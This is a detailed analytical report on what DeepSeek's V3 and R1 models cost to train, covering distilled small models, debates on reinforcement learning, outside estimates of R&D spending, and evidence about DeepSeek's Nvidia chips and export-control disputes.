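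### Small models trained on R1's answers

Once DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, it could pass on much of that model's skill with very little compute. R1's first round of fine-tuning, on several thousand examples that drew on R1-Zero's answers, brought the AIME score to 59.0. If each example had about 6,000 tokens, this fine-tuning took roughly a hundred-thousandth of V3's pretraining compute.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, without RL, on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times, so each model trained on 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens. The last column applies the six-operation rule to those totals.

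| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Fine-tuning compute, in 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 | 3.6–5.4 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 | 4.1–6.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 | 7.2–11 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 | 17–25 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 | 36–54 |
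| V3, for comparison | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 | 1134 | – |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat V3 on AIME by 16 points but trailed it by 10 on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. Fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the 18 trillion training tokens Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5. At V3's pretraining speed, fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model would have taken at most about 2,000 GPU-hours, costing $4,000.

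These costs leave out creating R1 and generating the answers the small models learned from. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the one trained on R1's answers.

### Whether RL creates ability or draws it out

RL did not work on every base model. DeepSeek first tried it on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. It scored 22.3 on AIME after RL, while Alibaba's ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9. So pretraining content seems to matter as well as model size.

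In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL mostly brings out what a base model can already do. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

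Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. In 24 of 25 cases from a school maths benchmark, the base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. They also found that distillation, unlike RL, could teach a model new kinds of reasoning. But their largest models had about a twentieth of V3's parameters, and RL might have different effects on a model of V3's size.

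*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that RL can create new abilities by improving simple skills until a model can chain them together. For example, if a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 80 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it solves the problem about 36 percent of the time. Whether that counts as a new ability or an improvement in an old one depends partly on the definition.

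*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both views using chess, where the researchers could control all the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then applied RL with chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mainly reinforced correct moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the models to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

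Shen and colleagues also found that for a given amount of RL compute, a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text or moves, predicted its score after RL well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. They found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on mathematical text. Outsiders can therefore still learn something about a model's pretraining from its score after RL, but only if they know how much RL the developer did and how.

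Whether RL draws out ability that V3 gained in pretraining or creates new ability, R1's scores would not be evidence that V3 had more pretraining than DeepSeek reported.

### How RL compute has grown since R1

R1 came early in a rapid expansion of RL. Khatri and colleagues write that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis' *Distillation is better than RL for small models* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining.

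SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* later reported that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thought o3 might instead have started from GPT-4.1. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also attributes GPT-5's progress to more post-training on a smaller model, and estimates that GPT-5 probably took less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

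*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that this is now true of leading developers generally, but one company that specialises in coding is weak evidence for that.

More RL compute does not raise scores indefinitely. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate on problems like those in its training followed an S-shaped curve:

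success rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (*C*mid ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the RL compute, *C*mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, so two developers could use the same compute on the same base model and get different scores.

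The training stages are harder to tell apart in DeepSeek's newer models, and no later pair offers as simple a comparison as V3's base model and R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and then distilling them into one model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all the model's post-training gains to better data and practice tasks, with no new training algorithm.

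### Mistaking R1's maths score for pretraining compute

Anyone who saw R1's maths scores in January 2025 and attributed them entirely to more pretraining would have overestimated its training compute. Epoch AI's work on reasoning models gives a rough idea of by how much. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was around ten times, with a range from one to 100. Yet the reasoning models had probably taken less than 20 percent more training compute than the non-reasoning ones.

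Epoch AI had too few DeepSeek models to fit the same curve for them. The settings DeepSeek disclosed imply that R1-Zero's RL took less than 1 percent as many operations as V3's pretraining. But if the tenfold figure applied to V3, the observer would infer that R1's base model had taken 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, or 26.6 million GPU-hours worth $53 million, and DeepSeek would seem to have hidden nine-tenths of its training.

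AIME is a poor guide to pretraining compute even for ordinary chatbots. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 23.3, although Meta used almost five times as much compute as Alibaba. The smallest model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers beat both with 28.9. If Alibaba pretrained that model on the same 18 trillion tokens as its larger models, the pretraining took less than 1/200 of the compute Meta used for Llama.

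The size of the mistake would depend on the test. R1 beat V3 by 2.3 points on MMLU, which would have given an observer little reason to suspect hidden pretraining.

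## Spending that the training-run figure leaves out

The $5.576 million is the price of renting enough H800s to train V3 once, with every design decision already made. DeepSeek also had to pay for the work that led to those decisions, but it has not published a total. Outsiders have estimated that cost from common industry practice and other AI companies' accounts.

### Renting and owning the chips

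Even for the final run, the dollar figure depends on DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour when it estimates other developers' costs. The table applies that range to the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported.

| Price per GPU-hour | V3 | V3 and R1 together |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.2 million | $4.4 million |
| $2.00 | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
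| $3.00 | $8.4 million | $8.8 million |

Assuming a different price per GPU-hour can double V3's estimated training cost, but no realistic price would raise it to $100 million, which would take about $36 per GPU-hour.

Buying the chips costs far more at the outset than renting them. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 used a market price of $30,000 for an H100, which puts 2,048 of them at $61 million. But training V3 occupied the cluster for only about 57 days, and DeepSeek still had the chips afterwards. Spread over four years of constant use, $30,000 comes to about 86 cents an hour. Servers, networking, electricity and buildings add to that, and idle time raises the cost of each hour of use. So $2 an hour is a reasonable charge for a busy cluster.

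### Experiments, earlier models and staff

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives enough detail for a rough estimate of what some of the experiments cost. It describes three large ones, which tested multi-token prediction, the new routing method and 8-bit arithmetic. Each compared two models of about 230 billion parameters, close to the size of V2. DeepSeek trained each model in the multi-token pair on 540 billion tokens. At V2's reported speed of 173,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, one such model would take about 93,000 GPU-hours. If all six models used that much data, together they took about 560,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.1 million. That is a fifth of V3's reported total. Researchers seldom describe ideas that failed, and this estimate covers only the large experiments that DeepSeek wrote up.

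V2 was a kind of experiment for V3, which reused its attention method and expert design. DeepSeek pretrained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, so at the same speed the run took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.8 million. How much of this to count toward V3's cost is a matter of judgment, since DeepSeek also released V2 as a model in its own right.

Before training R1, DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. R1's cost table leaves out this trial and the failed attempts on smaller models.

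DeepSeek's cost table covers only V3's "official" training, which presumably excludes any run that DeepSeek started and then abandoned. DeepSeek also gave no cost for collecting and filtering the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The final run itself probably wasted little, because DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and that the prediction error never spiked without recovering.

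Staff probably cost more than the final run. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. At $10 million a year, pay for the 230 days between the releases of V2 and V3 would come to $6.3 million.

### How V3 and R1 drop out of each other's accounts

V3's post-training cost only $10,000, partly because DeepSeek already had an internal R1 model to help write the fine-tuning data. V3's cost table leaves out the cost of training that model and, apparently, the cost of generating its answers for that data.

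The $294,000 in R1's cost table excludes the pretraining of V3, the model R1 was built on. V3's $10,000 post-training figure likewise excludes the cost of the R1-like model that its post-training relied on.

If Epoch AI is right, DeepSeek built the internal reasoning model on V2.5, used it in V3's post-training, and separately built R1 on V3's base model. Adding the two tables together includes V3's pretraining in R1's cost but still leaves out the internal model.

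The training-run figure probably leaves out only a small sum. If reinforcement learning for the internal model took as long as it did for R1-Zero, it cost about $200,000. Generating V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples would have taken under 10,000 GPU-hours at the average rate for R1's examples. The omitted spending would reach millions only if it also included V2's pretraining.

### Lambert's estimate

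Lambert tried to estimate the larger total from how developers normally work. They test ideas on thousands of small models, usually with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a large model will do from the results of smaller ones, to decide which ideas deserve a large run. This keeps expensive failures rare, but the small runs add up. For the post-training of Ai2's Tülu 3 model, Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the method, and only one of them would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

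Lambert guessed from experience that V3's pretraining experiments used two to four times the compute DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million to the cost of the final run. His guess is believable because the six large test models alone may have used a fifth as much compute as the final run.

Lambert also estimated in Interconnects that running the whole company cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million a year, including at least hundreds of millions for compute. He warned that he knew little about business costs in China.

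The compute part of this estimate seems high given Lambert's inputs. He cited outside estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s, and thought the chips had probably cost over $1 billion if they were H100s. An H100 does about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, so even the high estimate equals about 16,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, they would cost roughly $480 million, or $120 million a year over four years. SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, which would support Lambert's larger total, but that figure depends on a disputed chip count.

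DeepSeek's yearly spending, whatever the correct total, also covered V2, R1, the chatbot service and projects that never led to a release, so it is more than the cost of V3 alone. The $5.6 million training-run figure covers only part of what the company spent.

### What other developers spend on final runs

Few companies publish enough to show how their compute spending divides between final runs and everything else. Epoch AI has made estimates for three.

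Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. According to the documents, OpenAI's spending that year was $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for running models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for research compute. Adding the $3 billion for training gave a total of $5 billion in research and development (R&D) compute.

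Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between about April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. For most of the others, it estimated the number of computing operations and converted that to dollars. Together, the final runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending by these estimates.

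This percentage is uncertain because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024 and OpenAI has not explained how it separates research from training. If it spread the research cost over three years instead of two, R&D compute would rise to $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8 percent, but most of the money would still have gone to other work.

Better data came from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They disclosed their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. They allowed for a one-quarter delay between spending and release, and counted a shared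 base model only once.

MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year, and final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of it. Zhipu spent $216 million, with 12.3 percent going to final runs. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on those models from the total.

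Zhipu's share is more likely to be too high. The company's R&D figure includes fees paid to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its full R&D spending was larger.

### Applying the ratios to V3

The next table illustrates what DeepSeek's R&D compute would have cost if V3's $5.576 million had been the same share of the total as final training runs were at each company.

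| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending | V3's R&D compute at the same share |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $25 million |
| Zhipu | 12.3% | $45 million |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $58 million |

Lambert's guess implies $17 million to $28 million including the final run, close to the figure based on MiniMax. None of these amounts includes salaries. They are three to ten times what DeepSeek reported for the final run, but small compared with the billions that American companies were spending.

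The ratios may well not apply to V3, because they describe a whole company over a year, with several released models in the numerator and all its research in the denominator. DeepSeek's research budget also paid for other models it released in 2024, so charging all of it to V3 would overstate what V3 cost.

DeepSeek's position could raise or lower its ratio. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this idea and Zhipu does not, but three companies are too few to settle it. DeepSeek could also learn from others, but it trained in 8-bit arithmetic at a scale nobody had reported before and designed its own routing method, both of which take more experiments.

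The ratios also compare costs, and a dollar of research usually buys less computation than a dollar of final training, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs crash and engineers stop to find bugs. The ratio of computation could therefore be quite different from the ratio of costs.

DeepSeek's hardware also sets a loose limit on how much computing it could have done. In the 230 days between V2 and V3, a cluster of 2,048 chips could supply at most 11.3 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $23 million, slightly less than the figure based on MiniMax. The OpenAI ratio implies 29 million GPU-hours, for which DeepSeek would have needed other chips or a much earlier start. Either is plausible, since its parent company had bought 10,000 A100s years before.

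### The Shanghai listing

DeepSeek may eventually have to publish its own figures. It has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a share listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to a Reuters story summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (July 2026) that DeepSeek planned to finish its financial reports by the end of December and apply to list at the end of the year or early in 2027.

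No prospectus had appeared by late November, and on 22 November the Chinese business site Huxiu still described the listing as in preparation. DeepSeek had not disclosed how much it raised in its latest funding round. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) put the amount at $15 billion. Reporters had to identify the investors from company registration records (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026).

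A DeepSeek prospectus that disclosed compute spending for 2024 would be the best evidence yet of what V3 cost to develop. Chinese prospectuses normally contain three years of accounts, so one based on accounts to the end of 2026 should cover 2024, the year DeepSeek developed V3. Dividing the cost of V3's final training run by that year's R&D compute spending would give DeepSeek's own ratio, so outsiders would not need to use one from MiniMax or OpenAI.

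Even if DeepSeek published its accounts, its spending on compute might be hard to work out from them. MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for R&D, so its spending appears as bills from cloud companies. A company that owns its chips records their cost gradually, as depreciation, and may combine it with the cost of other equipment. If High-Flyer bought some of the chips, DeepSeek's accounts might show only what it paid its parent to use them, which could be well below the market price.

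A yearly total could put an upper limit on the GPU-hours DeepSeek used, but it would not confirm the reported 2.788 million. If DeepSeek's entire compute cost for 2024 turned out to be $30 million at market prices, for example, that would rule out a hidden pretraining run ten times the reported size, which would have cost $53 million.

### Whether the narrow figure misled

DeepSeek disclosed in its paper what the figure excludes, but its wording made the figure sound slightly more complete than it was. In the abstract, DeepSeek says V3's "full training" took 2.788 million GPU-hours, without mentioning prior research. In the introduction, it calls $5.576 million "our total training costs" one sentence before listing the exclusions. A reporter in a hurry could easily have quoted that total without them.

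DeepSeek's rivals gave less detail about their costs. Neither Sam Altman's figure of well over $100 million for OpenAI's training nor Amodei's "few tens of millions" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with an account of what it included. Meta published GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B but no price. DeepSeek gave the hours, the assumed price and the exclusions, so readers could at least work out what they were comparing.

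DeepSeek's decision to count only the final run was also normal. Epoch AI defines "training compute" the same way, though its work on GPT-5 shows how far this can differ from development compute. Epoch thought GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 had probably taken more once experiments were included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

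The fair comparison for V3's $5.576 million is another model's final training run at the same price per GPU-hour. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $62 million at $2 each. For GPT-4.5, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges gives about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. V3 looks very cheap beside either model. Newspapers are mostly to blame for making this real saving look far larger than it was, because they compared V3's figure with corporate budgets.

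The training-run figure is what it would cost to train V3 again for someone who already knew how. Lambert wrote that the number would have been true at face value if DeepSeek had released its full training data and code, since others could then have skipped the research. Without that data, a company that tried to match V3 in January 2025 with $5.6 million would have run out of money well before its final run.

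## How many chips DeepSeek had

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3, but not the rest of DeepSeek's hardware. Outsiders' estimates of the total go as high as 60,000 chips. Few of these outsiders explained how they reached their figures, and several had a commercial or political interest in the answer.

### The A100s and the export rules

The oldest chips are the best documented. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. NSDPI, a policy institute at the University of Virginia, wrote in 2025 that High-Flyer used them to build a cluster called Fire-Flyer II.

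Gregory Allen gave a similar account in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Citing the Financial Times, he reported that High-Flyer had also spent about $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many A100s.

DeepSeek did not acknowledge owning A100s until September 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by CTV News. It said in the supplement to the R1 paper that it had used them to prepare experiments on a smaller model. The admission did the company little harm, because High-Flyer had bought the chips legally.

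These A100s alone had enough computing power for a run of V3's size, so smuggled chips are not needed to explain how DeepSeek could have had that much. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At the 35 percent utilisation DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 A100s would perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of V3's pretraining in about 35 days. DeepSeek actually trained V3 on the H800s, using an 8-bit floating-point mode that A100s lack.

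US export rules determined what other chips DeepSeek could buy. In October 2022, the government barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links, including the A100 and the new H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them within the rules. The government barred those too in October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year between the two rules, although not all of that was for AI chips. High-Flyer bought H800s in that period, but NSDPI described the number as unknown.

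After October 2023, Nvidia sold the H20 in China. It is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running a trained model than to training one.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the most detailed count on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares crashed. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800 and H20 versions made for China. About 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading, research, training models and running models for users. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

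Allen gave a fuller breakdown of SemiAnalysis's count, which the table combines with the export rules. The last column compares Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China | SemiAnalysis's count | Speed relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 | About a third |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 | Equal |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 | – |
| H20 | Yes, as of January 2025 | 30,000 | About 15% |

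Because the H20 is so slow, the 50,000 Hopper chips in this mix have only about as much computing power as 24,500 H100s.

Very little of the method is public. Patel and colleagues referred readers to SemiAnalysis's paid Accelerator Model for more detail and put the end of the article behind a paywall. Allen described their sources as anonymous people in the industry. It is unclear whether DeepSeek had received all 30,000 H20s, because Patel and colleagues wrote of orders. In February, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a lower figure from Dylan Patel of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. The two counts are compatible if H20s make up the difference, and the lower one covers the chips most useful for training.

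The $1.6 billion works out to about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis probably calculated it by multiplying its chip counts by typical prices. It is therefore not separate evidence that the chips existed, and if the counts are too high, so is the cost. Patel and colleagues said they were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. That threshold is less than a third of their estimate.

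DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. DeepSeek might have exaggerated to attract researchers, but the advertisements are consistent with the company having far more than 2,048 chips.

### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

Alexandr Wang had earlier claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis gave the same total for Hopper chips overall, which Patel and colleagues wrote was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed".

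Wang presented the number as his "understanding" and gave no source in the remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted. The most likely explanation is that he had heard an estimate of 50,000 Hoppers and took "Hopper" to mean the H100, the best-known chip of that generation. Counting all 50,000 chips as H100s doubles the fleet's computing power and raises the number of chips that DeepSeek could not have bought legally from 10,000 to 50,000. NSDPI called even the reports of 50,000 Hoppers "unsubstantiated".

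Nvidia responded to the smuggling allegation almost at once, describing DeepSeek's work as "fully" compliant with US export rules (Saleem, *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*). Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on its sales.

### Whether DeepSeek had H100s

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official also said the company had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The story, which NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, included no chip count and no evidence for the "large volumes".

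Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it had acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number, and DeepSeek did not respond to the news agency's questions about the chips.

Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". This does not quite contradict Reuters' sources, because DeepSeek could have owned H100s without using them for these models. Nvidia also had limited information. In testimony to Congress in April 2025, Allen cited a report by The Information that smugglers had prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

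DeepSeek could have bought H100s on the black market in time for V3. Allen testified that no public evidence showed large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At Lambert's price of $30,000 per H100, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips, so three such deals would account for SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000. Allen also noted that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting it had violated US law.

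"Access" can also mean renting. Chinese companies are generally allowed to use restricted chips remotely if the chips are in a country where Nvidia can sell them and their owner is not Chinese. An official who spoke of large volumes could therefore have been counting chips that DeepSeek neither owned nor smuggled.

The design of V3 is the best evidence that DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Allen adopted Ben Thompson's argument that many of DeepSeek's engineering choices are ideal for chips with slow links. For example, setting aside part of each chip to move data makes much less sense on H100s. As Allen wrote, this strongly suggests that DeepSeek had many H800s, but it does not show that DeepSeek had no other chips. He mentioned Chinese news reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek later said it used 512 H800s for that training.

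Traces in the finished model only slightly narrow down which chips trained V3. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Will DePue analyzed traces of these patterns in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026. The method's results matched the developer's statement for all 24 models whose hardware was public. It identified V3's chips as Hoppers, but it cannot distinguish an H800 from an H200 or from the H100 module, which has faster links between chips than the H800.

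DePue also estimated that training V3 took 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. DePue calculated this from V3's active parameters and training tokens, assuming 35 percent utilisation and a run of two to three months. Like the earlier arithmetic, the estimate depends on DeepSeek's token count, so it does not independently confirm the reported number.

### Claims about Blackwell chips

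By late 2025, the accusations had shifted to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The US does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China, but in December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information's unnamed sources said that data centres outside China installed the chips and passed an inspection, and that workers then took the machines apart and shipped them to China.

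A senior Trump administration official made the same charge in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026). The official said the Blackwells were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips and, according to another Reuters story in Virginia Business, to claim that it had trained the model on Huawei chips. According to The Standard's *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips US official says*, an official named Peters confirmed that chip smuggling was "going on" when a congressman later raised the report at a hearing.

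DePue's analysis gave this accusation some technical support. Both versions of DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, have starting values that match those Blackwell chips produce. DePue reproduced the match for the smaller version on a physical Blackwell. The evidence shows that Blackwell chips created the starting values, and the same kind of chip probably did the training. It cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, and DeepSeek may have rented them abroad.

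In September 2026, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Two months later, The Information published *Alice Huang's Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*, which cited three people with direct knowledge of the investments. Huang was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms and denies smuggling any.

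Such reports make it easier to believe that DeepSeek would buy banned chips if it could. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, so DeepSeek would hardly be unusual if it used them. But reports about V4 in 2026 are weak evidence about V3 in 2024, when DeepSeek had far less money and fame and could still use the H800s it had bought legally.

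### The Nvidia records

In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. He said the records showed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted internal reporting that included DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

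This looks like confirmation from Nvidia, which made the chips. It would be the best evidence so far for DeepSeek's figure if Nvidia's engineers had watched the training run and counted the hours.

Both quotations, however, appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The sentence about GPU-hours, including the word "only", is in the abstract, and the phrase about co-design is in the introduction. Whoever wrote the Nvidia document almost certainly copied them from the paper, since an engineer who had measured the run separately would hardly have used exactly the same words. Moolenaar cited no logs or measurements suggesting otherwise.

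There is a little doubt about whether the internal report came after DeepSeek's paper. Moolenaar did not date the report. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, and DeepSeek published the paper on 26 December of that year. If an Nvidia employee wrote the report first, DeepSeek must have shared a draft or the figures with Nvidia. That would be evidence of a close relationship, but the number would still have come from DeepSeek.

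The borrowed wording also caused a misunderstanding about who designed what. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the phrase to Nvidia and applied it to R1. In the paper, DeepSeek was describing V3, and by "our" co-design it meant that its engineers had planned the model, the training software and the use of the chips together, not that they had designed the model with Nvidia.

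Nvidia may still have given substantial help. Moolenaar called it "extensive", though he also wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a commercial partner "deserving of standard technical support". Expert help from the chips' maker would make V3's reported training speed easier to believe. Moolenaar's argument depends on that speed being roughly right, because he complained that Nvidia had enabled DeepSeek to get nearly the best possible performance from inferior chips.

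Replying to Reuters about the military part of the letter, Nvidia said that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology. The company neither confirmed nor disputed the 2.788 million GPU-hours. The speed Nvidia's engineers measured when they trained the V3 design themselves is much better evidence than these records.

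### How much of the fleet V3 needed

A chip running nonstop for a year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours. The next table compares the 2.788 million GPU-hours reported for V3 with what different fleets could supply in a year, treating every chip as an H800. The last column shows the share of each fleet's yearly supply that a hidden run ten times as large would have needed.

| Chips | GPU-hours in a year | V3's share | Time for V3 if all the chips worked on it | Share for a run ten times as large |
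|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 17.9 million | 15.5% | 57 days | 155% |
| 10,000 | 87.6 million | 3.2% | 12 days | 32% |
| 20,000 | 175 million | 1.6% | 6 days | 16% |
| 50,000 | 438 million | 0.6% | 2.3 days | 6.4% |

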